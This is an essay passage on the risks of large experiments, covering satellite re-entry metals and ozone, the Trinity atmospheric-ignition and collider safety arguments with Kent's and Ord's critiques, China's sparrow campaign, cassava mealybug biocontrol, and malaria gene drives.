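### Satellites that burn up

The ozone layer may now be the subject of another experiment. Operators usually let old satellites burn up in the atmosphere so that they neither clutter space nor fall on anyone, but this leaves metal in the air. In 2023 Daniel Murphy and colleagues reported from aircraft measurements that about 10 percent of the larger sulphuric acid particles in the stratosphere contained aluminium and other metals from spacecraft. In 2026 Robin Wing and colleagues described a more direct observation, made after part of a Falcon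 9 rocket re-entered over Europe in February 2025. Their laser instrument in Germany detected about ten times the usual amount of lithium almost 100 kilometres up.

The main worry is aluminium oxide. Like the Antarctic clouds, it provides a surface on which harmless chlorine compounds can turn into forms that destroy ozone, and the reaction does not use up the oxide. It also absorbs and reflects radiation. In 2025, Christopher Maloney and colleagues modelled the release of 10,000 tonnes a year, an amount they thought satellites could produce by about 2040. In their simulation, parts of the upper atmosphere warmed by as much as 1.5 °C and the winds of the southern polar vortex weakened. Nobody has yet measured ozone loss from this source, and the size and surface chemistry of the particles remain uncertain.

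Pollution from satellites burning up on re-entry resembles CFC pollution in the late 1970s, with a plausible mechanism, growing emissions and no measured harm. There are again few producers, since SpaceX operates most working satellites. Substitutes are less certain. Engineers could use other materials or make satellites last longer, but a different metal could have unknown effects of its own, and satellites that survive re-entry could kill people on the ground. Clearer evidence might also take decades to appear. José Ferreira and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the particles could take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer. If so, the first measurable damage would come from satellites that had burned up decades earlier.

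## The first atomic bomb test and particle colliders

Unlike the makers of CFCs, the physicists who built the first atomic bomb considered a possible global catastrophe in advance and tried to rule it out by calculation. Half a century later, physicists did the same for particle colliders, machines that smash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at almost the speed of light. Such a calculation is hard to check because the only direct test is to run the experiment.

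### Could a bomb ignite the air?

On 16 July 1945, American scientists in the New Mexico desert exploded a device with about 6 kilograms of plutonium at its core. The explosion, known as Trinity, was equivalent to about 21,000 tons of TNT, according to *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026).

The bomb's energy came from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, needs enormous temperatures, which a fission bomb briefly produces. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, suggested that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

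Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the case against ignition in a report that stayed classified until 1973. They treated the problem as a balance of energy:

1. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), several million times as much as a typical chemical reaction.
2. The fast particles that result collide with other nuclei and keep the air hot.
3. The nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes.
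4. The reaction spreads only if fusion in each newly heated region produces more energy than the electrons lose.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. For their worst case, they assumed that every direct collision between two nuclei caused a reaction. Even then, the air lost more energy than it gained at every temperature. But the safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

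No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. The hot region would have to fill at least 1,000 cubic metres, because particles in a smaller one would carry their energy out before they could react. Heating that much air would take roughly 1,500 kilograms of fissile material, 250 times Trinity's core, even if all of it split and all the energy went into the air. In a larger fireball, escaping radiation would also take more energy from the hot electrons, which would quench the reaction.

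The physicists acknowledged a "distant probability" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. They also warned that a reaction might contaminate the whole world even if it died out within a few hundred metres. They thought further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The report is also dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test. The wartime calculations were probably similar, but Teller wrote in October 1945 that physicists had had to extrapolate further from known facts before Trinity. (He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, and this contrast supported his case.) In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood showed that neither the air nor the oceans can sustain such a reaction. The physicists of 1945 were therefore right, though they had weaker evidence. Igniting the oceans would take a bomb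 of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

### Three in a million

Popular accounts often say that the scientists put the chance of destroying the world at just under three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Robert Oppenheimer had travelled to Michigan to consult him about the danger. Compton had supposedly decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculations then came out slightly lower.

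There are good reasons to doubt this. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he said. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent adds in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller contains no probability of catastrophe and no basis for deriving one. When Kent asked Bethe about the number in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

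Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably said something like this, because Compton never corrected a story that made him look reckless. If so, the figure is evidence of how much risk one powerful official thought acceptable in wartime, not of how large the risk was.

Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first calculations. In a 1991 interview, which John Horgan published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Bethe called the idea that the atmosphere would catch fire "absolute nonsense". By the time of the test, the idea had become a joke. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that Enrico Fermi, another of the project's physicists, took mock bets on whether it would happen.

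### Strangelets and black holes

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, was built to collide gold nuclei. Before it started, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. The physicist Frank Wilczek discussed the possibility in print and called a disaster "not plausible", but questions about safety then multiplied in the media, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the collider's safety.

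A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. It would then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, attract another nucleus, and continue until it had converted the whole Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that this would require four things to be true:

- Strange matter is stable in large amounts.
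- Small lumps of it last long enough to be dangerous.
- Collisions can make such lumps.
- The stable form has a negative charge.

They considered each of these unlikely. A strangelet is cold and dense, and a collision is extremely hot, so making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. One model, which they thought greatly overestimated the odds, gave one dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so by that estimate the chance of making even one dangerous strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

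Worries about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, were mainly about black holes. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) says that each of its proton collisions releases about as much energy as two mosquitoes colliding. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, that is far too little to make a black hole, but some theories with extra dimensions of space allow tiny ones. Physicists expect these to evaporate at once through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted, but no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect it directly.

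A third fear was that empty space might not be in its most stable state. A violent enough collision could then start a bubble of a different vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

All these safety arguments depended on theories about conditions that nobody had fully explored. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who reduced the strangelet danger to a chain of doubtful "ifs". But they thought that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, "just isn't enough to assuage our fears", and they wanted evidence that did not come from theory alone.

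### The collisions that nature has already run

Cosmic rays, fast particles that travel through space, supplied this evidence. Some have far more energy than any particle in a collider. Ellis and colleagues estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the two main LHC detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its life. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and about 10³¹ across the visible universe, and the Earth and the stars still exist.

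A natural precedent, which advanced AI lacks, can be much stronger evidence than a calculation because it doesn't require anyone to know how the disaster would happen. But the natural event must be as dangerous as the artificial one. A cosmic ray hits a target nearly at rest, so whatever it creates flies on at high speed, while two beams colliding head-on can leave their products almost motionless. A fast strangelet would probably break up before it could absorb anything, and a fast, electrically neutral black hole could pass straight through the Earth, but slow ones might stay.

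Physicists dealt with this difference by looking for other natural collisions. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz considered strangelets made when cosmic rays collide with each other in space, which can leave slow products behind. Gas clouds forming new stars would sweep up these strangelets, and a strangelet would then destroy its star in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen.

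For black holes, Ellis and colleagues relied on evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. In theories with only five or six dimensions, black holes produced by cosmic rays would have consumed these stars long ago. With seven or more dimensions, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the planet would survive for billions of years.

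These arguments still need assumptions. Jaffe and colleagues showed that the Moon's survival is no evidence that the collider is safe if collisions produce strangelets only at rest, and only when nuclei as heavy as gold collide at RHIC's energies. If strangelets decay after a fraction of a second, those made in a laboratory could destroy the Earth, but none would last long enough to reach a star. The physicists found such combinations of assumptions contrived, and noted that inventing them does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely.

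### Small probabilities and large populations

Kent objected to what some physicists concluded from these limits. Dar and his co-authors had put the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth during its ten years of operation at less than 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, and called this a safe and stringent bound. Kent multiplied that bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The same calculation gives very different results for the other published limits.

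| Evidence | Upper limit over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon has survived collisions of iron nuclei at energies below RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae are rare | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| The Moon has survived collisions of iron with nuclei as heavy as gold, at energies below RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| The Moon has survived collisions of iron nuclei at RHIC's energies | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

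Kent thought no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people through, say, a radiation leak. If people are averse to risk, a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

Kent noted that these numbers are upper limits, not estimates. They depend on how many natural collisions have taken place, and the true risk may be zero. He objected to treating the limit alone as sufficient reassurance. Dar and his co-authors had said that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their limit would allow a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Jaffe and colleagues had described a limit of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error" in their first draft. After Kent's criticism, they removed the phrase, tightened their limits and said that they were not judging what risk was acceptable.

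An acceptable limit would have to be far lower. British nuclear waste policy required that any accident that might kill about five people have a yearly chance below one in a million. Kent calculated that applying the same standard to everyone on Earth means a yearly risk well below 10⁻¹⁵. Counting the people who could live during the Earth's next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. A better reply is that Kent's calculation leaves out the benefits. Kent partly accepts this, since research might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵. But then physicists would have to argue that the benefits justify the risk, after telling the public that the risk was negligible. Others compare the risk with natural ones. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth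 about once in 100 million years, so the chance of an impact over RHIC's ten years was five times the supernova limit. But a laboratory can choose not to run a collider, so its risk is avoidable in a way that the natural risk of asteroids is not.

### Only survivors can look back

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a cosmic ray had destroyed the planet, nobody would be here to notice, so people would find a surviving Earth whether such disasters were common or rare.

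*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to illustrate the problem. Suppose a catastrophe had a probability *P* of happening in the past, and people had a probability *Q* of surviving it. Given that people exist today, the probability that it happened is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is one half and *Q* is one tenth, the result is only 9 percent. If nobody could have survived, the result is zero however likely the catastrophe was, so the historical record is least informative about the worst disasters.

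In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to correct for this. For strangelets and black holes, they relied on the survival of objects whose destruction would probably have left the Earth unharmed. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old.

That method fails for a change in the vacuum, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as the light from whatever it had destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such bubbles were common, most regions of space would not last long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early, and very few on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that sterilising catastrophes happen less than once in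 a billion years. They combined this with a claim by Jaffe and colleagues, that nature triggers such events at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, to put the yearly collider risk below 10⁻¹².

Kent disputed both steps in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If a catastrophe can only strike a planet that already exists, early and late planets are equally likely to survive the few billion years that intelligent life needs, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence of how often such catastrophes happen. This objection is serious for asteroids and strangelets. But a bubble of new vacuum would also prevent planets from forming later, so Tegmark and Bostrom's argument seems to hold for the case where it is most needed. Kent also argued that, on the most cautious assumptions, nature triggers such events only 10 times as often as colliders do, which would raise the limit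 to 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or about 0.6 expected deaths a year at the population of the time.

### When the safety argument is wrong

No published analysis gives a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. But Michelangelo Mangano, one of Ellis's co-authors, spoke at a conference of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small raises the question of model error, the chance that the argument behind an estimate is itself mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed it in a formula:

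P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can supply only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is right. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total is

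10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The strangelet argument of Dar and his co-authors has about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has a 0.3 percent chance of error. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case did not account for survivor bias.

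The Castle Bravo test shows how such a flaw can escape experts who know that lives are at stake. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, about 700 times Trinity's yield. They understood the physics, but they left out of their model the reactions involving lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, which supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

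Bravo's actual yield was about twice the highest forecast. That factor is larger than the lowest safety factor for igniting the air, though the two numbers measure different things. The ignition report also deliberately exaggerated the danger, whereas the Bravo forecast was a best guess. But exaggerating the known reactions does not protect against a reaction missing from the model.

The weakest part of Ord's calculation is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. The table varies this number and keeps the others from the example.

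| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the last row, model error makes no difference. Physicists can reasonably say that this row is closer to the truth for strangelets, since a mistake about cosmic rays would not bring strangelets into existence. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has argued for a particular chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought that anyone who claimed it was that low needed to justify it.

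The formula does not rule out every action, even though no argument is certain. Dropping a pencil might destroy the world, but holding on to it is just as likely to, so the risk gives no reason to do either. The same reasoning is used in reply to Pascal's wager. For colliders, by contrast, physicists had described in detail possible mechanisms by which they could cause a disaster.

Using several independent arguments can reduce the risk of error, because a mistake in one need not affect the next. The case that black holes at the LHC would not be dangerous takes this form. If black holes evaporate, they are harmless. If they do not, the process that would remove their electric charge probably fails as well, because it depends on similar physics. Cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth long ago, with no visible effect. If black holes somehow lose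 their charge anyway, the survival of dense stars rules out the dangerous kinds.

It also matters who checks the arguments. Kent wrote in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the subject is global catastrophe, and he wanted one group to defend the experiment's safety and another to look for flaws. Four of the five physicists who wrote the LHC review worked in CERN's theory division, and Mangano had also co-written the main black-hole analysis on which they relied. A delay at Brookhaven could have given CERN an advantage. People with so much interest in the answer should not also decide how much risk is acceptable, although none of this shows that the physicists were wrong. Kent proposed that society agree on a limit on the risk before anyone builds the machine.

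He also suggested starting with a cautious series of experiments, which is possible at a collider because the danger is spread over billions of separate collisions. Ellis and colleagues expected the first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei at the LHC to be enough for an initial test of the model behind their strangelet argument. If every collision is equally dangerous, those thousand carry about one 200-millionth of the total risk.

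## Changing ecosystems on purpose: sparrows, a parasitic wasp and gene drives

Physicists could check the safety of colliders against collisions that cosmic rays already produce. Ecologists seldom have such a precedent, and adding or removing one species may affect dozens of others. Critics of planetary experiments therefore often rely on the general rule that large untested interventions in complex systems tend to go wrong. People have changed whole ecosystems on purpose thousands of times, so there is evidence for testing this rule. None of these changes covered the entire planet, but many were permanent.

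### China's war on sparrows

In 1955, while the Chinese government was drafting a plan for agriculture, farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows were eating their grain. He put sparrows, rats, flies and mosquitoes on a list of four pests for the country to eliminate. Biologists objected, as Frank, Wang and colleagues recount in *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025). Adult sparrows eat grain, but they also catch insects, which can make up 70 to 80 percent of their chicks' diet. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, pointed out that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered insect outbreaks and had to import birds. Zhu wanted more research before anyone acted.

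Mao went ahead, and in 1958 millions of people joined in. They tore down nests, smashed eggs and banged pots to keep the birds from landing until they fell from exhaustion. Within two years they had killed about two billion sparrows.

Killing predators can increase the number of their prey, because insects that birds would have eaten survive to breed. When Frank and colleagues removed between 1 and 20 percent of the predators in a standard predator-prey model, crop damage rose by as much as 40 percent in some runs, depending on the numbers they assumed. This result suggests that losing sparrows could matter even though other animals also ate crop pests.

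By 1959, insects were stripping the trees in many Chinese cities. That November the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat, and in March 1960 he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests to eliminate. China was already in the worst year of a famine that killed 16.5 to 45 million people from 1959 to 1961. The government reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though formal confirmation is hard to find.

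### Separating the sparrows from the rest of the famine

Historians had long suspected that the sparrow campaign made the famine worse, but nobody had counted the sparrows, and the campaign coincided with the Great Leap Forward, in which the state forced farmers into communes, moved labour into steelmaking and requisitioned grain. Any of these policies could have reduced harvests or caused hunger.

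Frank and colleagues scored how suitable each county was for sparrows using modern bird sightings and data on climate, soil and elevation. Officials at the time inflated harvest figures to meet targets, so the researchers relied instead on county histories that local committees compiled in the 1990s, when there was less pressure to exaggerate. They found usable records for 610 rural counties.

They then compared how harvests changed after 1957 in counties with high and low scores, a method called difference-in-differences. National policies affected both groups, so their harvests should have followed similar paths if sparrows had not mattered. Before the campaign, rice and wheat harvests in high-scoring counties were not falling relative to those in low-scoring counties, but from 1958 to 1961 they were. A county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3 percent of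 its rice and 8.7 percent of its wheat.

Some other policy might have harmed the same counties more, but the researchers found little correlation between a county's suitability for sparrows and its suitability for rice or wheat. Provinces that reported killing more sparrows did not expand steel production noticeably faster. More of their people did eat in communal canteens, though this pattern depended heavily on three provinces. In counties suited to sparrows, sweet potato output rose while rice and wheat output fell. Sweet potatoes grow underground, where locusts do less damage, whereas drought or a shortage of labour would probably have reduced all three crops. But the government also began to let farmers grow sweet potatoes for themselves after 1960, which weakens the comparison.

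Scaled up to the whole country, the results imply a loss of about 27 million tons of rice and wheat, almost 20 percent of the output lost during the famine. Frank and colleagues also attribute 1.95 million deaths to the campaign, or 6.5 percent of the famine's death toll.

The estimate for grain is more reliable than the one for deaths. The effect on mortality is clear in 1960, but over 1958–1961 it depends on how the researchers measure suitability. The more suitable half of counties had about five extra deaths per 1,000 people a year, but when they use the exact suitability score instead of two halves, they cannot distinguish the effect from zero. No county kept systematic records of insect numbers, so the researchers can only infer that fewer birds led to smaller harvests. For both national totals, they also assume that losses grew in proportion to the score.

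Biologists had anticipated the effect of killing the sparrows and had a precedent for it, so the case is weak evidence that nobody can predict how an ecosystem will respond. The government could also have tested the campaign by killing the sparrows in a few counties and waiting a year. VoxDev, a website on development economics, says that the logic of the campaign "was not irrational on its face" and blames a failure to anticipate second-order effects. Its other complaint, about campaigns that override scientists, fits the history better.

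### The wasp that saved cassava

In the early 1970s the cassava mealybug, a small sap-sucking insect, arrived in Africa on infested planting material from South America. It had no effective enemies there and spread at about 100 kilometres a year. Cassava was the staple food of more than 200 million Africans. Hans Herren, an entomologist at the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture in Nigeria, organised a search for whatever kept the insect rare in South America.

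Explorers first found a mealybug in northern South America that looked almost the same as the African pest but was a different species, and its parasites were of little use against the pest. In 1981 scientists found the right mealybug in Paraguay, along with *Anagyrus lopezi*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs inside the mealybug and whose larvae eat it from within.

Scientists in Britain quarantined the wasps before they went to Africa, to make sure that they carried no parasites of their own and were safe to release. Herren's team then bred them in Nigeria and released them at two sites in late 1981. Within three years the wasps had spread over about 200,000 square kilometres, and mealybug numbers had fallen and stayed low. The team also had a control group, which a planetary experiment never has: they used sleeves or insecticide to keep wasps away from some plants, and mealybugs multiplied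 there.

By 1988 the programme had released wasps at more than 50 sites, according to Neuenschwander, Herren and colleagues in *Biological control of the cassava mealybug, Phenacoccus manihoti*. Neuenschwander's *Biological control of the cassava mealybug in Africa* (2001) reports that the wasp established itself in 26 African countries and was the most successful of several natural enemies of the mealybug that scientists tried. Cassava yields recovered by about 50 percent. Economists estimated the benefits across 27 countries over 40 years at up to 20.2 billion dollars. Even at world market prices, which gave one of the lower estimates, the programme returned about 200 times what it cost. Popular accounts also say it saved 20 million lives, but that number is much less certain, because without the wasp many people would have planted other crops or received food aid.

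Staged testing doesn't explain this success, because the first release was already irreversible. Nobody could have recalled wasps that were spreading across tens of thousands of square kilometres a year by themselves, and the later releases only sped up a process that would probably have continued anyway. The work done before the first release protected Africa, above all the choice of a wasp that depends on one kind of host and becomes scarce when mealybugs do. Introducing it restored a check on one pest, which made it a narrower intervention than the sparrow campaign, which removed a check on many pests at once.

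### How often introductions succeed

One failure and one success are too few to establish a base rate, but biological control, the use of living enemies against pests, has a long enough record to do so. In 2016 Matthew Cock and colleagues reviewed 6,158 introductions of insects against insect pests up to the end of 2010. About a third led to a lasting population, and 10 percent controlled the pest satisfactorily. The success rate is higher when counted by pest, because people often tried several enemies against the same pest. At least one introduction worked against 172 of the 588 pests, or 29 percent.

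Fewer researchers have looked for harm. In 1997, Bradford Hawkins and Paul Marino found that 51 of 313 parasitic insects released in North America, or 16 percent, had been recorded on native species. Attacks on a native insect do not necessarily reduce its population, and in most cases nobody had checked whether they did. Plants are easier to monitor. In 2014, David Suckling and René Sforza reviewed 512 species released to control weeds and found that more than 99 percent had caused no known significant harm to other plants.

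So the general rule is right if "go wrong" means that the intervention fails to work, which happens about nine times in ten. It doesn't hold for disasters, since most releases have had hardly any effect. But the worst cases were very bad, which is hard to see from an average. In 1935 officials released cane toads in Australia to eat beetles in sugar cane. The toads did not control the beetles, and they poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. In the 1970s authorities on several Pacific islands brought in a predatory snail to kill a farm pest, and it wiped out dozens of species of native tree snail.

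The toad and the snail both eat many kinds of prey. Specialists have a much better record, although a specialist that is safe in one place can do harm in another. A South American moth whose caterpillars eat only cacti cleared huge areas of invasive prickly pear in Australia, which has no native cacti. After a later release in the Caribbean, it reached Florida by 1989 and began to attack rare native cacti. Authorities can also disregard test results. Experiments had shown that a weevil could feed on native North American thistles, but authorities there still released it against invasive thistles in the late 1960s, and it went on to damage the native ones.

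These rates come mostly from releases that specialists planned, so they are a poor guide to a mass campaign like China's. They are also an uncertain guide to gene drives, which have no record outside the laboratory.

### How a gene drive spreads

Normally each parent passes on one of its two copies of a gene, so an animal with a single copy of a new gene gives it to half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share. In the most common design, the new gene comes with instructions for CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome at the place where the new gene is missing. The cell repairs the break by copying the drive from the intact chromosome. More than 90 percent of offspring can then inherit it, as GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) explains.

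Suppose the copying succeeds in a fraction *c* of cases. An animal with one copy then passes the drive to (1 + *c*)/2 of its offspring, or 95 percent if *c* is 0.9. If *p* is the drive's share of all copies of the gene, mating is random and the drive does its carriers no harm, the share in the next generation is

*p* + *c p*(1 − *p*).

The table starts with a share of 1 percent and compares this drive with two genes that follow the usual rules of inheritance. One has no effect on survival, and the other kills every daughter that inherits it.

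| Generation | Gene drive (*c* = 0.9) | Neutral gene | Gene that kills daughters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 12% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 6 | 37% | 1% | 0.016% |
| 8 | 80% | 1% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |

A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. While the drive is rare, its share grows or shrinks each generation by a factor of (1 + *c*)(1 − *s*), where *s* is the fraction by which the drive reduces carriers' offspring. If *c* is 0.9, the drive spreads unless carriers have at least about 47 percent fewer offspring than other mosquitoes.

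Scientists are pursuing two gene-drive strategies against malaria. One disrupts a gene that female mosquitoes need to reproduce, so the population shrinks. Researchers at Imperial College London reported in 2018 that such a drive had eliminated caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main carriers of malaria, within 7 to 11 generations. The other strategy leaves the mosquitoes alive but unable to transmit the parasite. The Transmission Zero project at Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute has taken this approach, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

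By the same arithmetic, a small field trial of a self-sustaining drive may not remain small. Releasing a tenth as many insects, so that the drive starts at 0.1 percent, delays its spread by only about four generations. Real mosquitoes live in scattered populations and many die in the dry season, so a drive would need years to cross a region. It could still cross borders without anyone's permission, so a successful trial may already be the full release.

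Self-limiting designs avoid this. The daughter-killing gene in the table is the simplest, because its share halves each generation once releases stop. Oxitec, a British company, has released males with such a gene in Djibouti since 2024. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine has since announced a *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*, which should help researchers plan larger studies. In a split drive, the gene for the cutting tool sits elsewhere in the genome and is inherited normally. The new gene spreads only in mosquitoes that also have the tool, and the tool gradually disappears if it harms its carriers. A daisy-chain drive extends this to a series of genes, each driving the next. Nothing drives the first gene, so it dies out, followed by the others.

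These designs would let researchers find out whether the modified mosquitoes survive, mate and block the parasite in a real village, and stop the trial if something went wrong. Researchers would learn less about effects that appear only after years or over a whole region, such as the spread of mutations that make mosquitoes resistant to the drive. Self-limiting mosquitoes also have to be released repeatedly, which poor countries would struggle to pay for.

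### The decision about malaria

Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, and Africa had 95 percent of the burden, according to Fredros Okumu's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* in Think Global Health. Bed nets, drugs and other measures have averted 14 million deaths since 2000, but they are becoming less effective. One expert quoted in Malaria Consortium's *Africa* (2026) called insecticide resistance the biggest single reason progress has stalled since 2015.

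Okumu wants African countries to test gene drives themselves instead of rejecting them because of rumours, but he does not ask for an immediate release. Maya Rosen is more impatient. She argues in *Mosquitoes are a choice* that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease exists and people only need the courage to use it. That is too optimistic for gene drives, since no project has announced a release in the wild. In November 2026, SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* described the research as only "nearing Africa".

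Even trials without a gene drive have met resistance. In August 2025 Target Malaria, an international research group, released modified male mosquitoes in Burkina Faso. They had no gene drive, but the trial was one of the steps meant to come before releasing mosquitoes with one. The country's military government halted the group's work that same month.

The broader dispute came to a vote that October at the congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and campaign groups. More than 90 organisations had called for a moratorium on genetic engineering in the wild, according to GMWatch's *No “undo button” for nature* (2025). A softened version of the motion, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), cited the Rio Declaration and proposed that, for the time being, members not consider releasing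 modified wild organisms that can reproduce and spread in nature, a restriction that would have covered gene drives.

IUCN members narrowly rejected the amended motion, according to IISD's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). Beyond GM's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), which calls the outcome a loss for nature, puts the margin at one vote. Members also adopted a general policy on synthetic biology, with 88 percent in favour according to Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025), written by supporters of the technology. IUCN votes do not bind governments. A year later, countries meeting in Yerevan under the UN biodiversity convention made decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). National regulators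 still have to judge each proposed release.

Opponents of gene drives have good reasons for concern. A self-sustaining drive could spread to countries that never agreed to it, and releasing a second drive to overwrite the first would still leave modified mosquitoes in the wild. Governments could also do more against malaria by other means if gene drives were banned. Okumu notes that only 3.9 billion dollars was available in 2024, against a target of 9.3 billion. Supporters reply that more money for nets does not solve mosquitoes' resistance to the insecticide on them.

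The comparison with sparrows is weaker than it looks. *Anopheles gambiae* and its close relatives are a few of about 3,500 mosquito species, and ecologists have found no predator that depends on them. A drive that only blocks the parasite would leave the mosquitoes for predators to eat. Its main risks may be closer to those of a medicine, such as the parasite evolving resistance.

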